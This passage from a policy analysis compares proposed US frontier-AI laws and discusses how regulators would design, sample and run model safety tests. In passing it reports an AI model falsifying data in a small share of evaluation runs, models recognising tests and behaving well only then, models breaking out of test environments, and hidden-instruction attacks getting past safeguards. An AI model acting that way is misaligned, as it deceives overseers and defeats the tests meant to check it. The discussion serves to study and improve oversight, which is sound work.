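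The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this requires only that the risk of disaster be present or impending, so the Secretary could act against a model that is dangerous now even if no attack or accident is close. The Secretary would have to give written reasons but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. However, the bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export controls for that purpose, as they might have claimed to in June.

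The bill would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on auditing, risk disclosure and incident reporting for frontier models. Its supporters thought this a fair trade. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, pointed out that states would mostly keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for relying on competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement that Capitol Releases collected. That accountability would be limited, because although an IVO could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe, people harmed by those models could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

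Trahan has since removed the provision that safety groups most disliked, which would have overridden stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, call the revised text the least prescriptive of the three main bills now under consideration, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

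### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

The other two proposals came within two days of each other. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private IVOs would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official.

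That comparison is partly fair. In June, officials decided case by case while denying that developers needed permission. Under a statute, developers would at least know that they needed it. Whether they also knew what they had to show to get it would depend on the standards written under the statute.

Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models did unintended things that harmed other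 people.

Testing before internal use would cover models that never leave the company, which a rule that applied only at release would miss. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let CAISI make developers set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

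Maloy gave more modest reasons for backing the bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that Utah should stay free to write its own safeguards. Jacobs likewise called the bill a minimum that states could build on.

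Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait at the current pace of AI. The FRONTIER Act as introduced was no faster. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write the rules for IVOs. Once the first suitable licence was issued, very large developers would have had up to a year to hire an IVO, and the first report could have taken another six months. The government might therefore have waited two years to hear from an IVO about any model.

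This table sets out the federal proposals side by side:

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the standard | Who does the checking | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced in 2025 | Energy Department | Energy Department and outside evaluators | Yes, if the developer does not take part |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026; frontier part became the FRONTIER Act | IVOs, with methods of their own | IVOs that CAISI licenses | No section on this |
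| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced as H.R. 9925 | Developers and IVOs, within federal minimums | Auditors and licensed IVOs | Yes, by emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Published without Obernolte's backing | No binding federal safety standards | IVOs | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | New regulator in the Commerce Department | IVOs | Yes, each release needs approval |
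| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes |

California lawmakers have proposed the Assure Act, which would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). This would go well beyond the voluntary scheme that Newsom signed in September. In Washington, Schiff (2026) also called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, three months before he introduced his own bill. An auditor based at the company can watch a model being developed and talk to the people training it, instead of relying on the company's written records as an annual visitor would. But auditors who work alongside a company's staff for years may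 also come to see things as the company does.

### Who would pay

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay for most of the checking. A large developer would have to hire its own auditor and could pay it, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on what the auditor finds. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other.

The rules for IVOs are looser. The bill says a very large developer "shall retain" an IVO, which in practice means hiring one, but the section on IVOs does not repeat the ban on payment by results. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write, with a requirement that IVOs disclose their sources of funding. This gap is strange because a company has more to gain from a lenient IVO than from a lenient auditor.

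Large developers would also pay the government a registration fee set high enough "to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection covers only registration, in which a company files its addresses, owners and contacts, so the fee would not pay for licensing IVOs, reading their reports or preparing emergency orders. Taxpayers would presumably cover those.

The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees as well, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill.

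### What the companies want

Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which fits its stated preference for independent technical assessments under national law. It has also called for standards that would keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. Anthropic has published its own policy framework and draft bill.

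The companies have good reasons to want a federal law. They now answer to several states with slightly different rules, and to an administration that can take a model off the market without saying what would make it acceptable. They know more than anyone else about how to test a model, so lawmakers should listen to them. But a company that helps write the test has an interest in choosing one it already passes. In September a coalition wrote to ask that government, rather than the companies, set the standards.

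The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting that demand. The FRONTIER Act meets it only in part, because the government would approve an IVO's methods but not write them, and the developer would choose the thresholds in its own framework. Freedman would defend this approach, since he argues that lawmakers who try to write perfect, permanent rules will fail because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

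### Objections to the bills

Freedman's argument is a serious objection to any bill that would fix a pass mark in advance. OpenAI had to build a new hacking test for Astra because the model had probably memorised answers to the old one. A regulator who needed months of public consultation to change a test would quickly fall behind. The sponsors could answer that they are giving officials the power to update standards rather than writing scores into the law. That power helps only if officials have enough time and skilled staff to use it.

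The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a blueprint for frontier AI regulation that relied on CAISI as a gatekeeper. It concluded that the blueprint would constrain developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, it could approve models without examining them properly or delay them for reasons unrelated to safety. This risk is clearest in the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every release.

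The same analysis also casts doubt on the usual remedy of bringing in private assessors. The blueprint assumed that an industry of them would have to grow from nothing. The institute suggested that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress pays for the team.

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which still decides which models to cover by the computing power used in training. A smaller model could be dangerous if its developer had trained it more efficiently. The July text requires the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains, but allows the threshold only to be raised. The spending tests have the same limitation. Rep. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, presented its focus on a handful of companies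 as a strength, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That focus spares small firms the cost of an auditor, but it also means that no outsider would have to check a frontier model from a developer too small for the "large" tier. The developer would still have to report on the model, and the Secretary could still restrict it.

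A licensing law could address the Cato Institute's complaint about the unexplained decisions of June by making the government publish its standard and defend its decisions in court. Without a clear standard, the law would give a Commerce Secretary a firmer legal basis for the same kind of bargaining. Jacobs argues that the alternative is worse, because companies now write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". She and Cato both have a point, because in 2026 the companies' own controls failed several times and the government's response was improvised and largely secret.

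The current Congress will not settle any of these arguments. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then be in control, which should help Schiff, Trahan and Jacobs get hearings, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

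## How would a regulator write a test, and what would a pass prove?

Most of the bills in Congress leave the tests to be written later. Officials, or the private verifiers they license, would have to turn a phrase like "catastrophic risk" into a procedure that produces a score. Small choices in that procedure can change the result a lot. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, for example, GPT-6 Astra almost stopped attacking outside targets once the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

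### The parts of a test rule

A regulator writing a test starts by defining a harm narrowly enough to test for. "Helps with biological weapons" is too broad, because a textbook does that too. A workable definition specifies who gets the help, what they are trying to do and how much further they get than they would with a search engine.

The rule then needs a measure, which is nearly always a stand-in for the harm. Nobody can test whether a model would help a terrorist start an epidemic, so testers ask it virology questions instead. The scoring method can matter as much as the questions. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra crossed the warning threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

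The test conditions include the tools the model can use, the time it gets, whether its safeguards are on and how many attempts count. Gray Swan's hidden instructions got past Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases with 15 tries per scenario. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%. The higher figure is more useful to a regulator because a real attacker can usually try again.

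The remaining parts of the test are the sample size, the pass mark and the rule for retests. Lawmakers tend to argue about the pass mark, but it means little until they have settled the sample size and the retest rule.

### Fixing the test, the result or the plan

A regulator can set all of these parts or leave some to the developer. If officials fix the whole test, including the questions and the pass mark, developers know what to expect and the public can compare models. But developers can train for a fixed test, and it goes out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects permanent rules to fail for much the same reason.

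Other rules specify the required result and let developers work out how to demonstrate it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Rules like these stay useful as testing methods change, but they leave open what counts as proof, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same model.

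California's SB 53 requires only that the developer write a plan, publish it and follow it. This is a reasonable start for harms that nobody yet knows how to measure well, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because an official test written today might lock in a poor measure. But for hacking or virology, where usable tests exist, a plan alone gives the developer more freedom than it needs.

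A legislature could also combine these approaches by putting the result into law and letting an agency issue the tests. The agency could then replace the tests within weeks when they stopped working.

### China's test for public chatbots

China has come closest to specifying the test. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has nearly the same numerical requirements and took effect on 1 November 2025.

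Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals' rights and bad answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The main tests are as follows:

| What the provider tests | Minimum pool | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
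|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | All training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | All training data | 10% | At least 98% acceptable |

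Pairing the two refusal tests is good design, because a model that refused every question about Chinese politics or history would do well on one but fail the other. The standard also requires providers to update their question banks at least once a month.

However, the provider writes the questions. The authorities set the size of the question bank, the topics and the pass mark, but these requirements don't prevent a provider from choosing easy questions. Under TC260's document, the provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek also helped to draft the 2025 standard.

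The test gets its legal force from the filing process. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260-003 sets the standard for the security assessment that Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI requires. Providers submit the assessment report when they file their service with the authorities. But a report can conclude that a service only "partially" meets the requirements, and TC260-003 does not specify what happens then. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* describes the newer standard as "recommended". CSET, which translated it, thought it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

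A single pass mark also allows a model to pass while failing every question on one risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so a random 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might include only about 25 on any one of them. A model could get all 25 wrong, lose only 2.5 percentage points and still pass comfortably. This may be acceptable for offensive remarks, but a regulator worried about mass casualties would need a separate pass mark for each harm. TC260-003 tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons, but it doesn't set a test for any of these.

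### Luck, sample sizes and second attempts

Any test that samples questions involves some luck. Suppose a model would answer 88% of all possible test questions acceptably. It would reach the 90% pass mark about 2.7% of the time on a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. That seems a tolerable error rate for a single attempt.

If a model has a 2.7% chance of passing on each attempt, and the developer may try 20 times with fresh questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.027)^20, or about 42%. TC260-003 sets no limit on attempts, and neither does its successor in the section on testing a model's answers.

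The developer's odds are worse if the question bank stays the same. Suppose each of 20 attempts draws 1,000 questions from the same bank of 2,000, and the model answers exactly 88% of the bank acceptably and never changes an answer. Its chance of passing at least once is only about 7%. Monthly renewal makes the questions harder to train on, but it also gives a borderline model a new chance every month.

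Chance affects the result more when the sample is smaller. On the 300-question refusal test, a model whose true score is two points below the 95% pass mark passes about 10% of the time.

Banning retests altogether would be unfair, because good models can also fail by chance. A model with a true rate of 91% would fail the 1,000-question test about 12% of the time. It would be better for the regulator to make the developer report every attempt and to judge the model on the combined score. Over 20 attempts, the 88% model would have practically no chance of averaging 90%. The regulator could also raise the score needed on a single attempt. To be 95% confident that a model's true rate is at least 90%, it would have to require 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000.

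For catastrophic harms, even one failure may be too many, but a perfect test score only puts an upper limit on how often a model fails. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 1,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time. To show a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

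A small test can easily miss a rare fault. Apollo Research caught the model Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If it had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Rare faults matter because so many people use these models. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service with a million daily uses.

The 3/n rule also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use, which is seldom true. Ten thousand runs of one scenario give a precise estimate for that scenario and little information about others. Attackers also search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. A regulator should therefore ask for many different scenarios before many runs of each, and should use attackers who adapt to what they find.

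### Examining medical AI somewhat like a doctor

The FDA is working through a similar problem with medical devices, which it regulates separately from drugs. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks whether the agency should assess such devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and the FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers.

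The comparison with doctors is sensible. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. Medical examiners can't present a student with every possible patient either, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the new doctor at work.

A device would first go through benchmarking, meaning standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, including whether the device recognises an emergency, signals uncertainty and works equally well for different groups of patients. Too much caution also counts against a device, because sending everyone to the emergency department causes harm, as does refusing to help with things it should handle.

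The FDA would then look for confirmation under conditions closer to real care. This could mean running the device on past patients' data, running it in the background while doctors ignore its output, or testing it with actors playing patients. Independent clinicians might also review real cases, and the riskiest devices might need a full prospective study.

Companies would have to set the scope, methods, scoring rubrics, expert graders and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This would stop a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the score. The graders, including any language model used as a grader, would also have to be independent of the device company and the developer of the underlying model.

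Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say how much testing each level of risk would need. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency has asked the public how to choose sample sizes, and what to compare a device with when there's no single right answer. The same device could pass or fail depending on whether it is compared with a panel of clinicians, typical performance in practice or, for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, no care at all.

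The liveliest dispute is about how much evidence to require before sale. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the device and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, but its argument is good for products whose mistakes are limited and correctable. It is much weaker for frontier models, where a regulator would be trying to prevent a disaster and monitoring would detect it only after it happened.

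Frontier models differ from medical devices in other ways that affect the test. The FDA would examine the finished device rather than the underlying model, because prompts, guardrails and the user interface all affect how the device performs. A device also has an intended use, whereas a frontier model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer will never hear about.

The incentives differ too. A device company will do its best to get a high score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring result, so a developer that puts little effort into the test is more likely to pass.

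### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This measure does not depend on exam questions.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a test passage, testers record the probability p that the model gave it in advance. The average of −log p over the passage is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1. On average, that is about the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

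OpenAI measures a model's loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

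His best argument is that nobody knows what to test for. He wrote that he didn't know what the new capabilities would be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Unlike a test of virology alone, a general measure might warn of a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of. It would also be available before the later stages of training, early enough for a limit to affect what a company builds.

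Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good results. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

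The figures he published support the objection about reinforcement learning. They appear in a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), alongside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher means more capable:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

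If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. A regulator who relied on loss alone would have missed most of the progress from reinforcement learning.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Each measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any given limit than they are. A regulator could fix both problems by keeping its own secret text and measuring the loss per character on it, but that would not fix the problem with reinforcement learning.

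Outside observers mostly welcomed the data but doubted that one number would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a METR researcher who considered it a better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. California, New York and the EU all use computing power to decide which models to regulate, so perplexity might be more useful as a trigger for closer testing than as a pass mark.

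Kaplan instead suggests combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combined score would be harder to game, but someone has to choose the measures and their weights. Public scales of this kind exist, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges many benchmarks into one number. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which OpenAI's essays did not mention.

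### What a pass proves

Even if a regulator chooses a good measure and a large sample, a pass may be misleading, in ways that depend on the kind of test.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. For example, GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index, a gap that opened after the first stage of training. Someone who tested only GPT-4o would have underestimated what developers could get from models with that loss. Testers also often have little time, as Apollo and AISI did with Astra.

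A rule can deal with some of this by requiring testers to record how long they worked, which versions of the model they had and what tools they gave it. It could also require the developer to hand over the setup that gets the best results in its own tests, and to lose the pass if it is found to have held back a better one.

Leaked questions can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test where a high score makes a model look dangerous. That error at least leads to caution. In a test of safeguards or conduct, a model that has seen the questions may look too safe, because it may have learned the approved answers without learning to behave well elsewhere. This could happen under the Chinese standard, which suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and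 then test it again. Its sections on question banks do not tell providers to keep those questions out of the official assessment.

A model can also answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next. Suppose it has a 97% chance of giving an acceptable answer each time, whatever the question. If testers ask each question once, the model should easily meet a 90% pass mark. If they ask each question five times and require all five answers to be acceptable, its expected score drops to about 86%, and it will probably fail.

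Whether a regulator should look for a model's best performance or its worst depends on the harm. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the test should look for its best performance, since a patient user can ask many times and keep the best answer. A test of safeguards should look for the worst performance, because one lapse may be enough to cause harm.

The most troublesome problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Astra often showed this awareness in Apollo's tests, and Pachocki expects it to increase as models improve. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with real users, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. A model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test still gives a regulator good reason to worry.

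Apollo sensibly declined to treat Astra's low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence either way. A regulator could do the same by allowing a result of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. Testers would report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and a clean score would not count as a pass if that rate was above a set level. Developers would dislike this, because they could do everything right and still not get an answer. But the usual alternative is to record a pass that the evidence does not support.

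Passing even a well-run test therefore shows only that particular testers, working for a certain time on a certain version of the model, did not find the problem they were looking for. This can still be very useful. If skilled attackers with full access spend weeks failing to get past a model's safeguards, for example, an amateur will probably fail too. But a pass does not show that the model is safe, and a law that treated it as a certificate of safety would encourage developers and the public to stop looking for problems.

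### The case for secret and regularly renewed questions

Secrecy is the simplest protection against leaked questions, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen, even by accident. The FDA has asked whether qualified third parties should hold test data that companies cannot see. The White House goes much further with its hacking benchmark, which is classified.

Secret questions may not stay secret, however, because the developer may be able to read them when a tester sends them to a model on the developer's computers. Questions also become too easy as models improve. Replacing them regularly deals with both problems, and for some tests the new questions can come from recent events. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench used security flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have memorised them. A regulator could do the same every few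 months with newly disclosed flaws. Virology questions would take longer to replace, because experts have to write and check them by hand.

Outsiders can find mistakes in a public test, and a developer that fails can see why. A secret test with a faulty answer key could keep a good model off the market for months before anyone noticed. According to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), the main benefit of benchmarks is that people can compare models directly on the same data and with the same scoring. If the questions change, scores from different years may no longer be comparable.

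Most of these advantages remain if the regulator keeps only the current questions secret. It can publish the harm being tested for, the conditions, the scoring method, the pass mark and some sample questions. It can also release each set of questions after retiring it, unless the questions would help an attacker. Some questions can be reused in the next set so that statisticians can put the scores on a common scale. An independent expert with the right clearance can hear appeals. Chris McGuire's objection to "secret, voluntary rules" would not apply to this scheme, because the developer would know the rules, though not the current questions.

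China's monthly renewal has little of this benefit, because the developer being tested also writes and keeps the questions. Secrecy works only if someone else holds them.

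## Who should run the tests?

Keeping test questions secret requires someone other than the developer to hold them, but testing also involves getting access to the model, drawing out its abilities and judging the results. Developers could do this work themselves and send their results to a regulator for review. A government could test models with its own staff, or license private testers and require developers to use them. Public or private evaluators could also work inside a company while it builds the model.

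Roughly, the four arrangements compare as follows:

| | Developer tests, regulator reviews | Licensed private bodies test | Government tests | Evaluators work inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knows the model best | Good, but few people have it | Strong on weapons and intelligence, weaker on new AI methods | Grows as evaluators learn how the company works |
| Access | Complete | Whatever the law or a contract provides | Whatever the law provides, plus classified information | Deepest of any outsider's |
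| Security | Few new people see secrets | More firms hold sensitive material | Clearances and classified computers | Material stays on site |
| Speed | Fastest | Fast if there are enough testers | Slow if the agency lacks staff | Fast, as work starts during training |
| Independence | Lowest | Depends on who chooses and pays the tester | High towards developers, less so towards politicians | Depends on the employer, and may fade |
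| Capacity | Grows with the company | Can grow with demand, but starts small | Limited by budgets and government pay | Needs a permanent team at each company |

Developers have the most skill and the most access to the models, but they are the least independent. The other arrangements are meant to make testing more independent without losing too much skill or access.

### Developers testing themselves: the aviation example

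In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could belong to a government agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release.

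In practice, the FAA leaves much of the certification work to manufacturers. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, some Boeing employees, known as "authorised representatives", do this work for the agency, including approving designs, while remaining on Boeing's payroll. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the programme's lead administrator was a Boeing vice-president. An FAA office supervises the company's work, and the agency issues the final certificate. The arrangement uses the people who know the aircraft best and spares the FAA from hiring thousands more engineers.

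The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, as the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, contributed to both crashes. A fault in a single sensor could set it off.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, drew on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records. It blamed the plane's two fatal crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. According to a passage quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing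 had failed to class MCAS, a flight-control system, as safety-critical and had played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In preliminary findings that March, the House Transportation Committee (2020) had already pointed to "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorised representatives, who were Boeing employees acting for the FAA. The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

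The Transportation Department's inspector general, whose job is less partisan, criticised the delegation too. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS and lacked adequate guidance for new technology in existing aircraft. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), almost two years after the second crash the agency still had not set up thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs and was struggling with limited engineering resources.

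Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the certification system was not broken but could improve. He had a point, since flying had become much safer over the previous two decades while manufacturers' employees did some of the certifying. The crashes show that a regulator's review is of little use if the regulator does not understand what it is reviewing, but they do not prove that a company's employees can never certify its products.

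Two features of the MAX case should worry AI regulators. Boeing's own classification of MCAS influenced how closely the FAA examined it, and AI developers also classify their own models, as OpenAI did with Astra. The MAX also had a shortcut to approval because it was a variation on an approved design. The EU's Code of Practice offers a similar shortcut by letting developers skip outside evaluation when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

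Anthropic's formal proposal is also closer to FAA practice than Amodei's essay suggests. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary the company published with the essay, proposes that developers test their own models and that at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of that work. Reviewing a developer's tests takes less time than repeating them, but a reviewer could miss a weakness that the developer never tested for.

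### Private testers in competition

Private testers might be more independent than a developer's staff and easier to recruit than civil servants. The best-known plan for them comes from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe two weaknesses in the usual approaches. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules end up making political choices that voters never gave them. Their solution works as follows:

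1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or withdraw a licence.

All the private regulators would have to meet the government's standard to keep their licences, so they would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will also attract investment in better testing technology, which they doubt the public sector would build. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) contains an early version of the idea. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the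 argument that AI agents could let small private teams do far more of the work of governing AI.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government would announce a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would then judge whether each applicant's methods could give "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make dangerous toxins. At first the group would have little more than this general principle to guide it. It would re-examine the companies often and add more precise requirements as it learned.

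The example also shows the plan's main difficulty. A government can count car accidents to see which private regulator's customers have too many, but it cannot rank red-teaming companies by the number of biological attacks they failed to prevent, because it hopes there will be none. It would have to judge the companies' methods, which takes much of the technical skill that the plan was meant to let it do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will need such skill to oversee the market.

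Another problem is the small number of customers. The plan needs several private regulators, so that a developer can switch and the government can shut one down while others remain. But there are only about five leading developers. A regulator with two of them as customers would lose half its business if one left, which would make it hard to give either of them bad news. Hadfield and Clark do not expect regulatory markets to suit every case, and these markets may work less well for frontier models than for banking or self-driving cars, where regulators could have many more customers.

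### The dispute over California's private verifiers

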